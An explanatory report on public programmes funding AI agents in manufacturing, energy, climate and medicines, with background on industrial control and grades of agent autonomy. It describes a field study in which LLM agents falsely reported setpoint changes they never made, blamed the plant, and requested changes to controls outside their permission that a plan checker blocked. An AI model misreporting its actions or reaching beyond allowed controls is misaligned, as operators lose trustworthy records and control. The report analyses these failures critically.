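# Agentic AI in industry, energy, climate and pharmaceuticals: what public programmes aim for and what safety questions they raise

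## What AI agents are and how industrial plants are controlled

AI agents, also called agentic AI, are artificial intelligence systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through software or machines. Most current agents rely on a large language model (LLM), trained on text and other data, to interpret instructions and write plans. Agents first became common in programming and office work. Governments now pay to bring them into factories, power grids, climate services and drug development. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), for instance, promises support for agents adapted to manufacturing, and China published a plan called "AI + Manufacturing" in January 2026.

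An AI agent's mistake in a plant can ruin a batch, damage equipment or injure people, whereas a mistake in an office document may waste someone's afternoon. The harm a mistake can do depends on what the agent can change and on whether a person or another machine checks its output before it reaches the equipment.

### The agent cycle

An agent works in a cycle. It reads the situation, plans a step, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. A tool is any software the agent may run, such as a database query, a simulation or a command that writes a new value to a machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own coding agent in nearly the same way, and its *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* adds a step in which the agent verifies its work before repeating the cycle.

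The language model does only part of this. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, describes how software collects the task's objective and a description of the plant's current state, then puts both into a prompt template, a standing text that sets out the model's role and instructions. The model works through intermediate steps and produces text, which ordinary software turns into something a machine can execute, such as a command with a named variable and a number. The model never opens a valve itself, because other programs carry out its request or refuse it. An EU research call, CORDIS's *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*, calls the model the agent's "brain" and says designers must add methods for splitting a complex task into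 subgoals, short-term and long-term memory, and external tools.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, ran this cycle on real equipment. They had LLM agents operate an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that dries the air for a test chamber. In each run, the agent could change one setpoint, the target value that a controller holds. One task was to raise the dew point, a measure of moisture, of the air leaving the chamber into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point climbed towards the top of the band. Across both tasks, the agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs.

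The agents' weak step was reading the result. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had never made. One agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes while its responses described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant. The share of unsupported claims depended heavily on the model. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in what the agent had just read. With gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. Even this lower share is too high to use the agent's own account as the record of what it did.

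### From sensor to boardroom

In some chemical reactors, two liquids react in a stirred tank and give off heat, which is carried away by cold water running through a jacket around the tank. The equipment that keeps the tank at the right temperature is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as opposed to office computing. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures the temperature in the tank. A controller compares the measurement with the target temperature, or setpoint, say 80 °C, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the valve on the cooling water, makes the correction, and the loop runs again.

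Loops can sit inside one another. The temperature loop may set how much cooling water should flow, and a faster loop then holds that flow. NIST puts the cycle times of such loops between milliseconds and minutes. Engineers can also run equipment open-loop, on fixed settings that don't respond to the result, or in manual mode, where people do all the controlling.

The reactor's controller is likely to be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that controls a machine or process using fixed logic an engineer wrote beforehand. A refinery or a drug factory links many local controllers into a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends them their setpoints. Pipelines and power grids, whose equipment lies far apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre polls the remote sites, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints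 as needed.

Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with allied agencies, describes the levels as follows.

| Purdue level | What it holds | On the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The thermometer and the cooling valve |
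| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen and the software behind it |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The production schedule and the historian, a database of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, planning and accounts |

According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. Joo and Kim's agents instead did the job of a level 2 operator, sending new setpoints to the PLC.

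Plants with dangerous processes have an additional layer, a separate safety instrumented system that brings the process to a safe state when it reaches a dangerous limit. The system typically has sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves. On the reactor, it might cut off the feed and fully open the cooling at 110 °C. A safe state is one in which the plant can stay without harming anyone, and some equipment may need to keep running to maintain it. After the feed stops, for example, the liquid already in the tank keeps reacting and still needs cooling and stirring.

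Engineers keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controls because a fault in those controls may itself create the danger. A safety system that shared their sensors, computer or network could fail along with them. For a long time, the two systems had no physical or logical connection. NIST notes that some newer designs, called integrated control and safety systems, let the two communicate, so that the ordinary controls receive information from the safety system. These designs must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511.

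Where the safety instrumented system is still separate from the ordinary controls, an agent that can write only to those controls cannot disable the trip at 110 °C. But engineers design the safety system against events they have identified beforehand. An agent that held the reactor at 92 °C all night could spoil the batch without triggering the trip.

### Meanings of "without human intervention"

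Descriptions of AI agents often use the terms "autonomously" and "without human intervention". Engineers used the second phrase long before LLMs existed. The 1984 entry for *automatic control* in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as control of an operation without human intervention, in response to predetermined conditions. The reactor's PLC meets that definition because it responds to conditions that people set in advance. The 2013 entry for *automatic operation* describes a mode in which the control equipment performs all its functions with no action by an operator. The same machine can run in this mode at some times and in manual mode at others.

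The EU's AI Act uses autonomy to help define what counts as AI. It covers systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy", which one of its recitals explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs so little autonomy that producing a recommendation by itself from inputs a person typed in is enough. But the system must also infer how to produce its output, so the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A simple thermostat is therefore not an AI system, even if it runs a boiler unattended all winter, while an LLM that can only advise an operator is one.

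Researchers also define autonomy in different ways. Xia calls a system autonomous if it copes with open and partly unpredictable conditions by reasoning about them as they arise, whereas an automaton needs a closed and predictable setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without the user's involvement.

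The phrase covers two separate questions, whether people wrote the rules in advance and whether a person approves each action. A thermostat follows rules that people wrote, but it acts without anyone's approval. An advisory LLM follows no such rules, and its output has no effect until a person acts on it.

### LLM agents beside older automation

The simplest controller is the thermostat, whose behaviour is simple enough to write out in full: it compares a temperature reading with a set value and adjusts the heating accordingly. Electropedia's *automaton* (2013) gives a temperature controller as an example.

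Model predictive control, which process industries have used for decades, adds a forecast. The controller holds a mathematical model of the reactor. At each step it searches for the series of valve positions u₁, u₂, … u_N that minimises

Σ [ (y_k − r)² + λ(u_k − u_{k−1})² ], with u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max.

Here r is the setpoint, y_k is the temperature that the model predicts k steps ahead, and λ is a weight that penalises abrupt moves. The controller makes only the first move, then measures again and repeats the search. This may or may not count as AI under the EU's definition, because the European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes systems that speed up well-established optimisation methods.

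A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error. Designers would let it practise on a simulation of the reactor and score each attempt, for example by rewarding yield and penalising overheating. The result is a neural network that takes in the readings and outputs a valve position. The designers decide which valves it controls, but they can't tell by inspecting the network, as they could from a thermostat's rule, which position it will choose in a state they never tried.

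| Controller | What it may change | How quickly | Can engineers list its possible actions in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One output | At once | Yes, and which action follows which reading |
| Model predictive control | A fixed set of valves or setpoints, within hard limits | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes, as ranges; the exact move follows from the model and the formula |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | The outputs that its designers gave it | Often milliseconds | Yes, as ranges; its choice in a given state emerges only by running it |
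| LLM agent | Whatever its tools reach | Seconds to minutes per cycle | Only if other software restricts them |

Joo and Kim's live runs help justify the last row. Every command went through a plan checker, which is fixed software with no AI in it that rejects a proposed action if it breaks a set limit. The checker tested whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently changed something on the plant, and whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last one. It rejected 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen named a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too big a step.

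Eleven of the fifteen requests were to change the chilled water setpoint. This control was off limits, but the agent was following sound engineering advice, because the plant's own operating knowledge recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. The experiment also made such requests more likely, since the researchers told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use. Agents with better instructions would presumably have made fewer. Still, nobody could have listed the requests beforehand, and two further commands named a setpoint that the plant does not allow to be changed by command. The researchers could list the possible effects, for instance one humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%, but only because of the checker. Developers also usually build some randomness into an LLM, as CISA points out, which makes prediction harder still because the same readings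 may not produce the same answer twice.

An LLM agent is much slower than a PLC and could not run a loop that must react within a tenth of a second. Joo and Kim's software prompted the agent every ten minutes. That was frequent enough for this plant, because after the first accepted command the dew point took 15 to 21 minutes to enter its band, and the chamber temperature took about an hour when it reached its band at all. An LLM agent therefore fits best above the fast loops, choosing setpoints for PLCs to hold. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), whose physical experiments used small, slow laboratory systems, proposes that even in this role agents should at first only recommend setpoint changes and flag unusual conditions, and get direct control later, if at all.

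### Four grades of authority

Scales for dividing work between people and machines are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their running example is an agent that helps somebody research and write a report, and several of their distinctions concern who drafts and who edits. Four grades are enough for a control room. Suppose an agent has analysed last month's data and found that the reactor makes less unwanted by-product at 78 °C than at 80 °C.

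- The agent advises. It shows the suggestion and its reasons on a screen. The operator, if convinced, types in 78. The agent has no connection through which it could change the setpoint.
- The agent acts after approval. It prepares the change, and the software sends 78 to the PLC once the operator presses a button. This is the arrangement that engineers call a human in the loop.
- The agent acts unless vetoed. It announces that the setpoint will go to 78 in ten minutes, and the operator can cancel.
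- The agent acts alone. It changes the setpoint to 78 and logs the change. The operator may read the log later and can still switch the loop to manual.

At every grade, the PLC keeps holding the temperature and the safety instrumented system still trips at 110 °C. Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, with one message and one button. But if the operator is away from the desk, the reactor stays at 80 °C under approval and goes to 78 °C under veto. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has a separate level for veto, which Feng and colleagues' five roles don't include.

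A grade of autonomy describes how far people are involved in an action. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, agency, for how much the agent is able to do. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. On the reactor, an agent that acts alone on one setpoint between 78 and 82 °C may well be less dangerous than one that needs approval but can propose changes anywhere on the site, if the operator has stopped reading the proposals. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so it doesn't have to rise with the model's ability. A plant can limit a very capable model to giving advice, or let an agent make small temperature changes alone but require it to ask before changing the feed. Joo and Kim's agents acted without human approval, but they changed only one setpoint at a time and each change went through the checker. The system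 also checked for recent changes by a person, which gave people priority without requiring them to approve anything, but this check was never triggered because nobody adjusted the plant during the 14 runs.

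## What the European Union's Apply AI Strategy funds

The European Commission adopted the Apply AI Strategy, a non-binding policy paper, on 8 October 2025. The money it describes reaches companies and universities later, through calls for proposals under the EU's spending programmes. One therefore has to read both the strategy and the calls to find out how much autonomy the EU is paying for and what checks come with it.

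### Aims, money and the "AI first" policy

The European Commission reports that only 13.5% of EU businesses use AI, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones. These percentages cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how many companies run agents. The Commission wants more businesses, especially smaller ones, to use AI, and wants them to buy European products where they can. It also wants Europe to build its own frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time.

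The Commission is "mobilising" around €1 billion for the strategy. Most of the sum comes from four programmes: Horizon Europe, which pays for research; the Digital Europe Programme, which helps put digital technology into use; EU4Health; and Creative Europe, for culture and media. All four existed before the strategy, so it directs EU spending more than it increases it. The Commission does not divide the €1 billion among the strategy's ten industrial sectors and the public sector. An even split would give each about €90 million, including manufacturing, which has 2.2 million enterprises. The Commission expects the money to attract further investment.

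On its policy page for the strategy, the European Commission describes an "AI first policy", under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they "make strategic or policy decisions", while weighing its benefits and risks. A chemical company whose reactor makes too much by-product would ask early on whether AI could help. The policy doesn't oblige the company to use AI, or to prefer an agent to model predictive control, which may well work better.

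The Commission defines AI agents as "AI systems that can independently make decisions and take actions". They understand language, reason about tasks and act autonomously towards objectives set beforehand. The definition leaves open whether a person approves each action, so it arguably covers agents that act only after approval as well as those that act alone.

### Where the strategy names agents

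The European Commission announced the strategy in *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake*, where it promised support for agentic AI in "sectors such as manufacturing, environment and pharmaceuticals". Newspapers repeated the list. Cyprus Mail (2025), for example, reported that the measures included agentic AI for manufacturing, climate and pharmaceuticals.

The strategy confirms this only for manufacturing, where the Commission commits to supporting a frontier model and AI agents adapted to the sector. It will also help manufacturers pool their data through trusted third parties, so that developers have enough to train on and companies keep their secrets.

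For climate, the Commission plans an open-source model of the Earth system, which would improve weather forecasts and let users explore "what-if" scenarios. Local authorities would get digital twins based on this model, which are computer models of their area updated with incoming data. For medicines, the Commission plans a drug discovery challenge aimed at conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and certain cancers. The winner receives advice on reaching the market and computing time at the AI Factories, which are hubs built around Europe's supercomputers. For energy, the Commission plans models that forecast, optimise and balance supply and demand.

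Annex 3 of the strategy gives each action a target date. The European Commission lists these for the sectors in question:

| Sector | Action | Does it name agents? | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Support a frontier model and agents adapted to manufacturing | Yes | Q4 2026 |
| Manufacturing | Fund "acceleration pipelines" that take AI from the laboratory towards use | No | Q4 2026 |
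| Manufacturing | Strengthen a test facility that helps makers of AI-powered machines with certification | No | Q4 2026 |
| Energy | Support models for forecasting, optimisation, digital twins and balancing | No | From Q1 2026 |
| Energy | Set up a community of practice on trust in AI for critical energy operations | No | Q4 2026 |
| Climate | Deploy an open-source Earth-system model and related services | No | From Q4 2025 |
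| Climate | Deploy a local digital twin for rebuilding after disasters | No | Q4 2026 |
| Medicines | Launch the drug discovery challenge | No | Q4 2026 |
| Medicines | Write guidance on AI in monitoring side effects and in regulatory work | No | Q4 2026 |
| Healthcare | Support the deployment of agents for healthcare professionals | Yes | Q2 2026 |
| All sectors | Launch the Frontier AI Initiative | No | Q1 2026 |

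The difference between the announcement and the text matters for safety because an agent, as the Commission defines it, takes the action itself, while an Earth-system model calculates a forecast and somebody else decides how to respond. A balancing model could be used in either way, since a grid operator can show its output on a screen or connect it to the controls.

The strategy also mentions agents in areas that the announcement left out. The healthcare action covers administrative tasks as well as medical ones. Public administrations are to receive a toolkit for building "generative and agentic AI solutions". In the passage on space, the Commission promises to support agentic systems with safety built into their design.

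The Commission undertook only to "support the development" of AI agents for manufacturing by the last quarter of 2026, which it could do by publishing a call. techUK, a British trade body for technology companies, overstated this commitment when it told its members that agentic AI "will be deployed" in manufacturing by then, to optimise production lines and logistics. Entries that begin with "from" give a starting date but no deadline.

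By the end of 2027, a European network of experts is to write guidelines on how a hospital should validate an AI system on its own patients and keep monitoring it once in use. Annex 3 contains no equivalent for manufacturing or energy. The closest measures are the test facility, which helps individual companies through certification, and the community of practice.

The Commission describes the community of practice in a single sentence. The community is meant to foster trust in AI for critical energy operations and to work closely with projects on digital twins and on preparing for extreme weather. Elsewhere in the strategy, the Commission blames slow progress in grid management partly on "strict safety requirements", along with fragmented governance and too little data-sharing. A separate EU roadmap on digitalisation and AI in energy was to fill in the details. Grid operators may learn which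 systems deserve trust if they share test results and near misses, but if the community meets mainly to encourage adoption, trust could rise without any change in how reliable the systems are.

The Commission consulted few people about manufacturing, even though it planned agents for that sector. About 15 experts attended one manufacturing meeting and about 10 attended the other. The two energy meetings, which were open to all, drew around 280 and 250 people.

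### The call for next-generation agents

The main research funding for agents comes from a Horizon Europe call, *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*. The call has a budget of €38 million and funds two projects at €19 million each. If the Commission counts this budget towards the €1 billion, it makes up about 4% of the total.

EU programmes grade technology on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, where 9 is a proven system in normal operation. According to Ideal-ist, a network of national contact points for EU research funding, work under this call starts at level 2, where researchers have formulated a concept, and ends at level 5, where they have tested it in realistic surroundings. Even a successful project will therefore finish well short of a product a factory could buy.

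The Commission says projects should contribute to "some of" two outcomes. The first is a significant improvement in the autonomy, robustness and reliability of agents, through better planning, memory and reasoning. The second is groups of agents that coordinate without a central controller and achieve more than a single agent could. The suggested research topics include agents that plan and optimise for themselves, agents with memories that support "lifelong learning", and agents that can reason about images and other data besides text.

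The Commission says much less about checks. It says agents should come with "appropriate validation and monitoring techniques" but leaves applicants to decide what is appropriate. None of the suggested research topics concerns validation or monitoring. Applicants must set indicators and benchmarks, but these are meant to show that the project is making progress. They may also try their results at the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies test AI in realistic conditions, but this is optional.

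The call's scope and expected outcomes don't mention human oversight or include the word "safety", although the Commission wrote in the strategy that support for agents was needed "with safety and security as integral features". A good consortium may add operator approval, a plan checker or an emergency stop anyway, but the topic text gives it no reason to. Some of what the Commission asks for also makes checking harder, because an agent that keeps learning in service may behave differently from the version its developers tested.

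Applicants also had a lot of freedom over where to apply the agents. At an information day in January 2026, officials told them that they could pick a single sector, provided the plan was ambitious enough for the funding, or go beyond the sectors in the strategy. The call itself singles out data analytics and coding as promising uses, so the two winning projects might not involve production lines at all.

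The Commission was stricter about who could take part, accepting only organisations established in the EU or in one of eight other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea. The eight did not include the United States or China. A European firm controlled by a company in an ineligible country had to provide guarantees.

By the deadline of 15 April 2026, consortia had submitted 83 proposals. Independent experts marked each one out of 15 and found 64 good enough to fund. Funding all 64 would have cost €1.17 billion, about 31 times the budget. The Commission retained two, both with full marks, and put one more on a reserve list. Eleven of the proposals that missed out had scored 14 or higher, so the budget was the limit rather than the quality of the proposals. The published results don't name the winners. EU rules allow five months to inform applicants and another three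 to sign the grants, so the deadline for signing is mid-December 2026.

### The call for self-running laboratories

A second Horizon Europe call funds laboratories that run their own experiments. The call is part of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Commission launched alongside the Apply AI Strategy to pool money, data, computing power and researchers. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes the pilot phase as five topics worth about €100 million in total.

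Such a laboratory works in a closed loop, like the reactor's temperature control, but it runs experiments instead of moving a valve. If chemists want a better electrolyte for batteries, for example, the AI system picks a mixture of solvents and salts, a robot prepares it, instruments measure how well it conducts, and the system uses the result to choose the next mixture. The loop can run all night. According to Ideal-ist's *Automated Scientific Discovery*, which reproduces the full text of the call, the Commission wants projects to add this kind of control to laboratories that already have a good deal of automation, without rebuilding them. The field is materials science, and the possible uses include batteries, carbon capture and drug discovery. The call is therefore one way that the announcement's agentic AI for pharmaceuticals may still come about.

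The Commission asks for as much autonomy here as in the agents call, but this time the request itself includes conditions. Laboratory equipment should "semi- or fully autonomously" plan, run and analyse experiments, and agentic AI is among the suggested approaches. Applicants should show how the loop incorporates "human oversight and interaction to ensure accuracy, safety, and ethical compliance". Agents should plan, act and learn "within a validated safe pipeline", and systems should be secure and robust by design.

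These phrases are better than nothing, but they leave the hard decisions to the applicants. The Commission doesn't define a validated safe pipeline or say who should validate it. In the battery laboratory, the pipeline could be a plan checker that rejects any mixture with unlisted solvents and any temperature above 60 °C, or a procedure that the chemists approved once, before the first run. Oversight is also undefined. A chemist who approves every experiment provides it, but one who reads the log the next morning could claim to as well, hours after a dangerous mixture had gone into the oven.

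The two calls may differ because people associate laboratories with flammable solvents and robot arms, but agents in general with software. Yet the agents in the general call are meant for sectors that include manufacturing and energy, where a wrong action can do more damage than in most laboratories.

This call opened on 13 October 2026, not on 22 September as NKFIH, Hungary's research funding office, had told applicants. The deadline remained 2 February 2027, so applicants lost three weeks. NKFIH had also said that the call would fund three projects at €10 million each, but it opened with about €9 million per project. The total fell from €29 million, as listed by DevelopmentAid's *Automated Scientific Discovery* (2025) in December 2025, to €26.5 million. The difference probably went to a separate €3 million call for automated discovery in food, which officials had added in a May 2026 draft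 of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027*. CORDIS's *Automated Scientific Discovery*, which preserves an earlier wording, still lists alternative proteins and fertilisers among the uses of the main call, but the final text drops both.

### The Frontier AI Initiative

Most of the large models that agents rely on come from American and Chinese companies. In response, the Commission planned to launch the Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. The initiative would bring together Europe's leading companies and research groups and hold EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models. Winning teams would get free time on the EU's supercomputers, and public authorities, scientists and businesses would be able to use the models.

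A plant operator could run an open model on its own machines, with no connection to a foreign cloud service, and nobody could withdraw or alter the model in the middle of a production run. It might still perform poorly as an agent. Joo and Kim found their highest rates of unsupported claims in a large open-weight model.

Research grants under the initiative's name come later than its launch date suggests. The contents list of the European Commission's *Digital, Industry and Space*, the relevant part of the Horizon Europe programme, includes a 2027 call for frontier AI that is "safe and computationally efficient". The May 2026 draft adds a second call, on methods for scaling up high-performance models. It also contains a 2027 call for large-scale pilots of AI-driven platforms in the energy system. These pilots would bring AI closer to use in real grids than anything in the agents call. The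 Commission had not adopted the draft as of May 2026, and its contents may have changed since.

### The delivery record to December 2026

Twenty of the actions in Annex 3, including all three for manufacturing, have a target date in the last quarter of 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, the clearest progress is in research funding. The Commission has closed and evaluated the call for agents, and the call for laboratories is open, but neither has produced a working project yet. The Apply AI Alliance, the forum through which companies, researchers and civil society groups advise on the strategy, is also in place.

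The rest is difficult to judge from outside. On 17 November, the Commission held a summit in Brussels to mark the strategy's first year. The press release, *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, reports nearly 1,000 guests, plus 2,500 online, and announces a prize for three start-ups. It doesn't give the number of actions the Commission has completed, or any news of the manufacturing agents, the drug discovery challenge or the energy community of practice.

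An earlier progress report, from April 2026, covered the AI Continent Action Plan, the wider programme that includes the strategy. *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission counted 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas" that widen access to them. A call for interest in much larger "gigafactories" had drawn 76 responses covering 60 sites. These are achievements in computing capacity, but they don't show whether any agent works reliably in a plant, or whether anyone has checked.

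In the strategy, the Commission also promised an AI Observatory by mid-2026, with indicators of AI's impact in each sector. The Commission intends to use its monitoring to propose a target for public and private investment in AI. A plant manager deciding whether to let an agent control a setpoint would learn more from a count of failures than from a spending target.

### Criticism and the Commission's answers

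Some critics think the Commission is going too fast, or at least in the wrong order. In *Apply AI* (2026), Virginia Dignum, a researcher in responsible AI, calls "AI first" the wrong starting point. She argues that organisations should start with Question Zero, which asks what they want to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is the right means at all. She grants that the Commission mentions weighing benefits and risks, but objects that a default in favour of AI puts the burden of proof on those who doubt it.

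The Commission had partly answered this concern at the launch, when its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in a statement quoted by European Pharmaceutical Review that "Putting AI first also means putting safety first." The policy, read literally, also only asks organisations to consider AI. But neither reply fully addresses the burden of proof. In a plant with dangerous processes, engineers normally expect whoever proposes a change to show that it is safe. If managers take "AI first" as an instruction, an engineer who objects to an agent may have to show that it is dangerous, and for a new kind of system that evidence often doesn't exist yet. The agents call does little to ease this concern, because it required applicants to promise progress on autonomy but let them decide how much to do about validation.

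The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society in EU lawmaking, backed the European Commission's strategy in January 2026 and called for swift, concrete action, especially for smaller companies. It also argued that Europe should make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths while others compete on speed and scale. That would be a reasonable plan for industrial agents, because their buyers have good reason to pay for reliability, but it would need far more money for testing than the two calls set aside.

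The most recent push for speed came from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, who presented a blueprint to von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) took its headline from his warning and reported calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), Snabe had planned to deliver the report in March but brought it forward because AI was advancing so quickly. He proposes ten initiatives, each with steps to complete within 12 months, and one of his principles is preserving human agency. His six priority sectors include advanced manufacturing but not climate. Energy appears only as something AI needs, alongside computing power.

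Snabe's proposal to certify AI models is the one that bears most directly on agents in plants. A certificate could help a factory that cannot test a model itself. But much of what makes an agent safe or dangerous lies outside the model, in the tools the agent can call and the software that checks its commands, so the same certified model could be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

Von der Leyen welcomed the blueprint and said that European innovation must reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months". The Commission has said it will review the recommendations. The two projects that won the Commission's own call for agents are only now due to sign their grants, fourteen months after the strategy.

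## What China, the United Kingdom and the United States fund

Unlike the European Commission, China's government has set a target for the number of agents in its industry. The United Kingdom has run a prize for agents that help with design, and the United States is mostly funding agents that do research. The budgets are hard to compare because some cover only agents and others cover all kinds of AI. For safety, the budgets matter less than what each programme lets agents do and which checks it requires as a condition of funding.

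### China's "AI + Manufacturing" opinions

China aims to have 1,000 "high-level industrial intelligent agents" by 2027. The target comes from *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a policy document that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with seven other government bodies and posted on 7 January 2026. By the same year, the ministry wants 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical application scenarios in wide use, and 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy. A scenario is a defined use of AI, such as spotting surface defects or scheduling a production line. The ministry also wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models.

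MIIT doesn't define "agent" or "high-level agent", so a program that answers mechanics' questions about a pump and one that sets the temperature of a furnace could both count toward the thousand.

The opinions contain no budget either. The ministry plans to draw on existing funding channels and a national AI investment fund, and hopes these will attract other capital. It encourages local governments to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which make it cheaper for smaller companies to run AI. Leading firms and the large state-owned enterprises are to be the first to develop and apply agents.

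An appendix sets out what the ministry wants from each industry, and the role of agents varies a good deal.

In steel, MIIT asks for large models and agents that handle vision, prediction and decision-making. They should monitor the condition of critical equipment, adapt process parameters, trace defects to their source and optimise scheduling across the whole steelworks, with "real-time intelligent adjustment". This seems to mean that the systems would make changes as well as recommend them, but the ministry doesn't say whether an operator should approve the adjustments.

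For chemicals, it calls for AI to monitor plant safety, predict equipment failures and adapt the process as conditions change. It mentions agents only to say that better industry data should help developers train them. In the reactor example, the wording on adapting the process would allow AI either to suggest 78 °C to the operator or to write 78 to the PLC.

The ministry's most ambitious plans are for machine tools, which cut and shape metal under computer numerical control. It wants agents built into machine tools and industrial robots to increase their "autonomous decision-making, analysis, and execution capabilities". It intends the tools to perceive their situation in real time, learn, decide and act in a closed loop, and production lines to rearrange themselves when a customer changes an order. The closed loop leaves no obvious point for a person to approve each step, even though a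 wrong cut cannot be undone.

Neither the passage on medicines nor a separate item on biomanufacturing mentions agents. For medicines, MIIT wants AI to screen candidate drugs, design molecules, plan how to synthesise them and manage supplies so that pharmacies don't run short. It also calls for an automated, high-throughput system for making drug compounds. The biomanufacturing item comes closer to process control, because AI would optimise the temperature, acidity and oxygen level of a biological reaction.

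In a second appendix, the ministry advises companies to begin with business management and with research and design, then phase in testing and production. It gives no reason for this order, but companies would start where mistakes do the least damage. It also advises them to validate a model through trial operation in "actual production environments" before relying on it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* proposes that an agent should only give recommendations during such a trial, but the ministry doesn't suggest this.

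### China's planned rules for agents

China's industry ministry, MIIT, is pushing for more agents and also plans to manage them. It wants to build a "categorized and graded" management system and explore ways to register agents, authenticate their identity and manage their access.

In a steelworks that runs forty agents from six suppliers, for example, a register would record which agents exist and who runs them. Authentication would let the furnace's control software verify that a command came from the scheduling agent rather than an intruder. Access management would let that agent read furnace temperatures but not change them. A grading system could place an agent that writes shift reports under lighter rules than one that adjusts the furnace. The ministry hasn't explained whether the grades would depend on an agent's authority, the harm it could do or something else.

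In Joo and Kim's experiment, access management would have stopped the 15 commands that specified a forbidden setpoint, but not the ten that specified too large a change. A plant would therefore still need limits on the values themselves.

For AI in industry generally, the ministry also plans standards for grading and evaluating AI systems and for responding to emergencies, along with monitoring to give early warning of risks. It plans guidelines for reporting and sharing information about AI risks across the supply chain. These could be the most useful part of the opinions, because one factory would learn from another's failure. Their value depends largely on whether companies must report ordinary malfunctions or only cyberattacks. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out,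 and many of the specific measures, such as detecting deepfakes and protecting training data, are about security.

The ministry encourages companies to test industrial models regularly for hallucination, accuracy and robustness, and to filter the models' inputs and outputs. Output filtering could include a plan checker, but the ministry mentions only "abnormal inference outputs". It suggests that factories measure how often a model misses a fault or raises a false alarm, but sets no maximum for either. The opinions do not require a person to approve an agent's actions, or a safe state for the plant to return to if an agent fails. Other Chinese rules on industrial safety may fill these gaps.

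The thousand agents are due by 2027, but the register and the grading system have no deadline beyond a general promise to improve safety governance by that year. MIIT also does not make funding depend on the register or the grading system. A local official who must deliver agents by 2027 therefore has a clearer incentive to count agents towards the target than to wait for the rules.

### What Chinese officials report from factories

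Figures from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) suggest that agents are already common in some plants. According to CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, the ministry reported that over 30% of manufacturers earning at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) a year were using AI by the end of 2025. In "pioneer-level" smart factories, a grade for the most advanced plants, agents covered over 70% of business scenarios. These factories had accumulated more than 6,000 specialised models.

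The 30% figure and the 13.5% that the European Commission reports for EU businesses measure different things. The Chinese figure leaves out small manufacturers, which usually adopt technology later, and the European one covers businesses in every sector.

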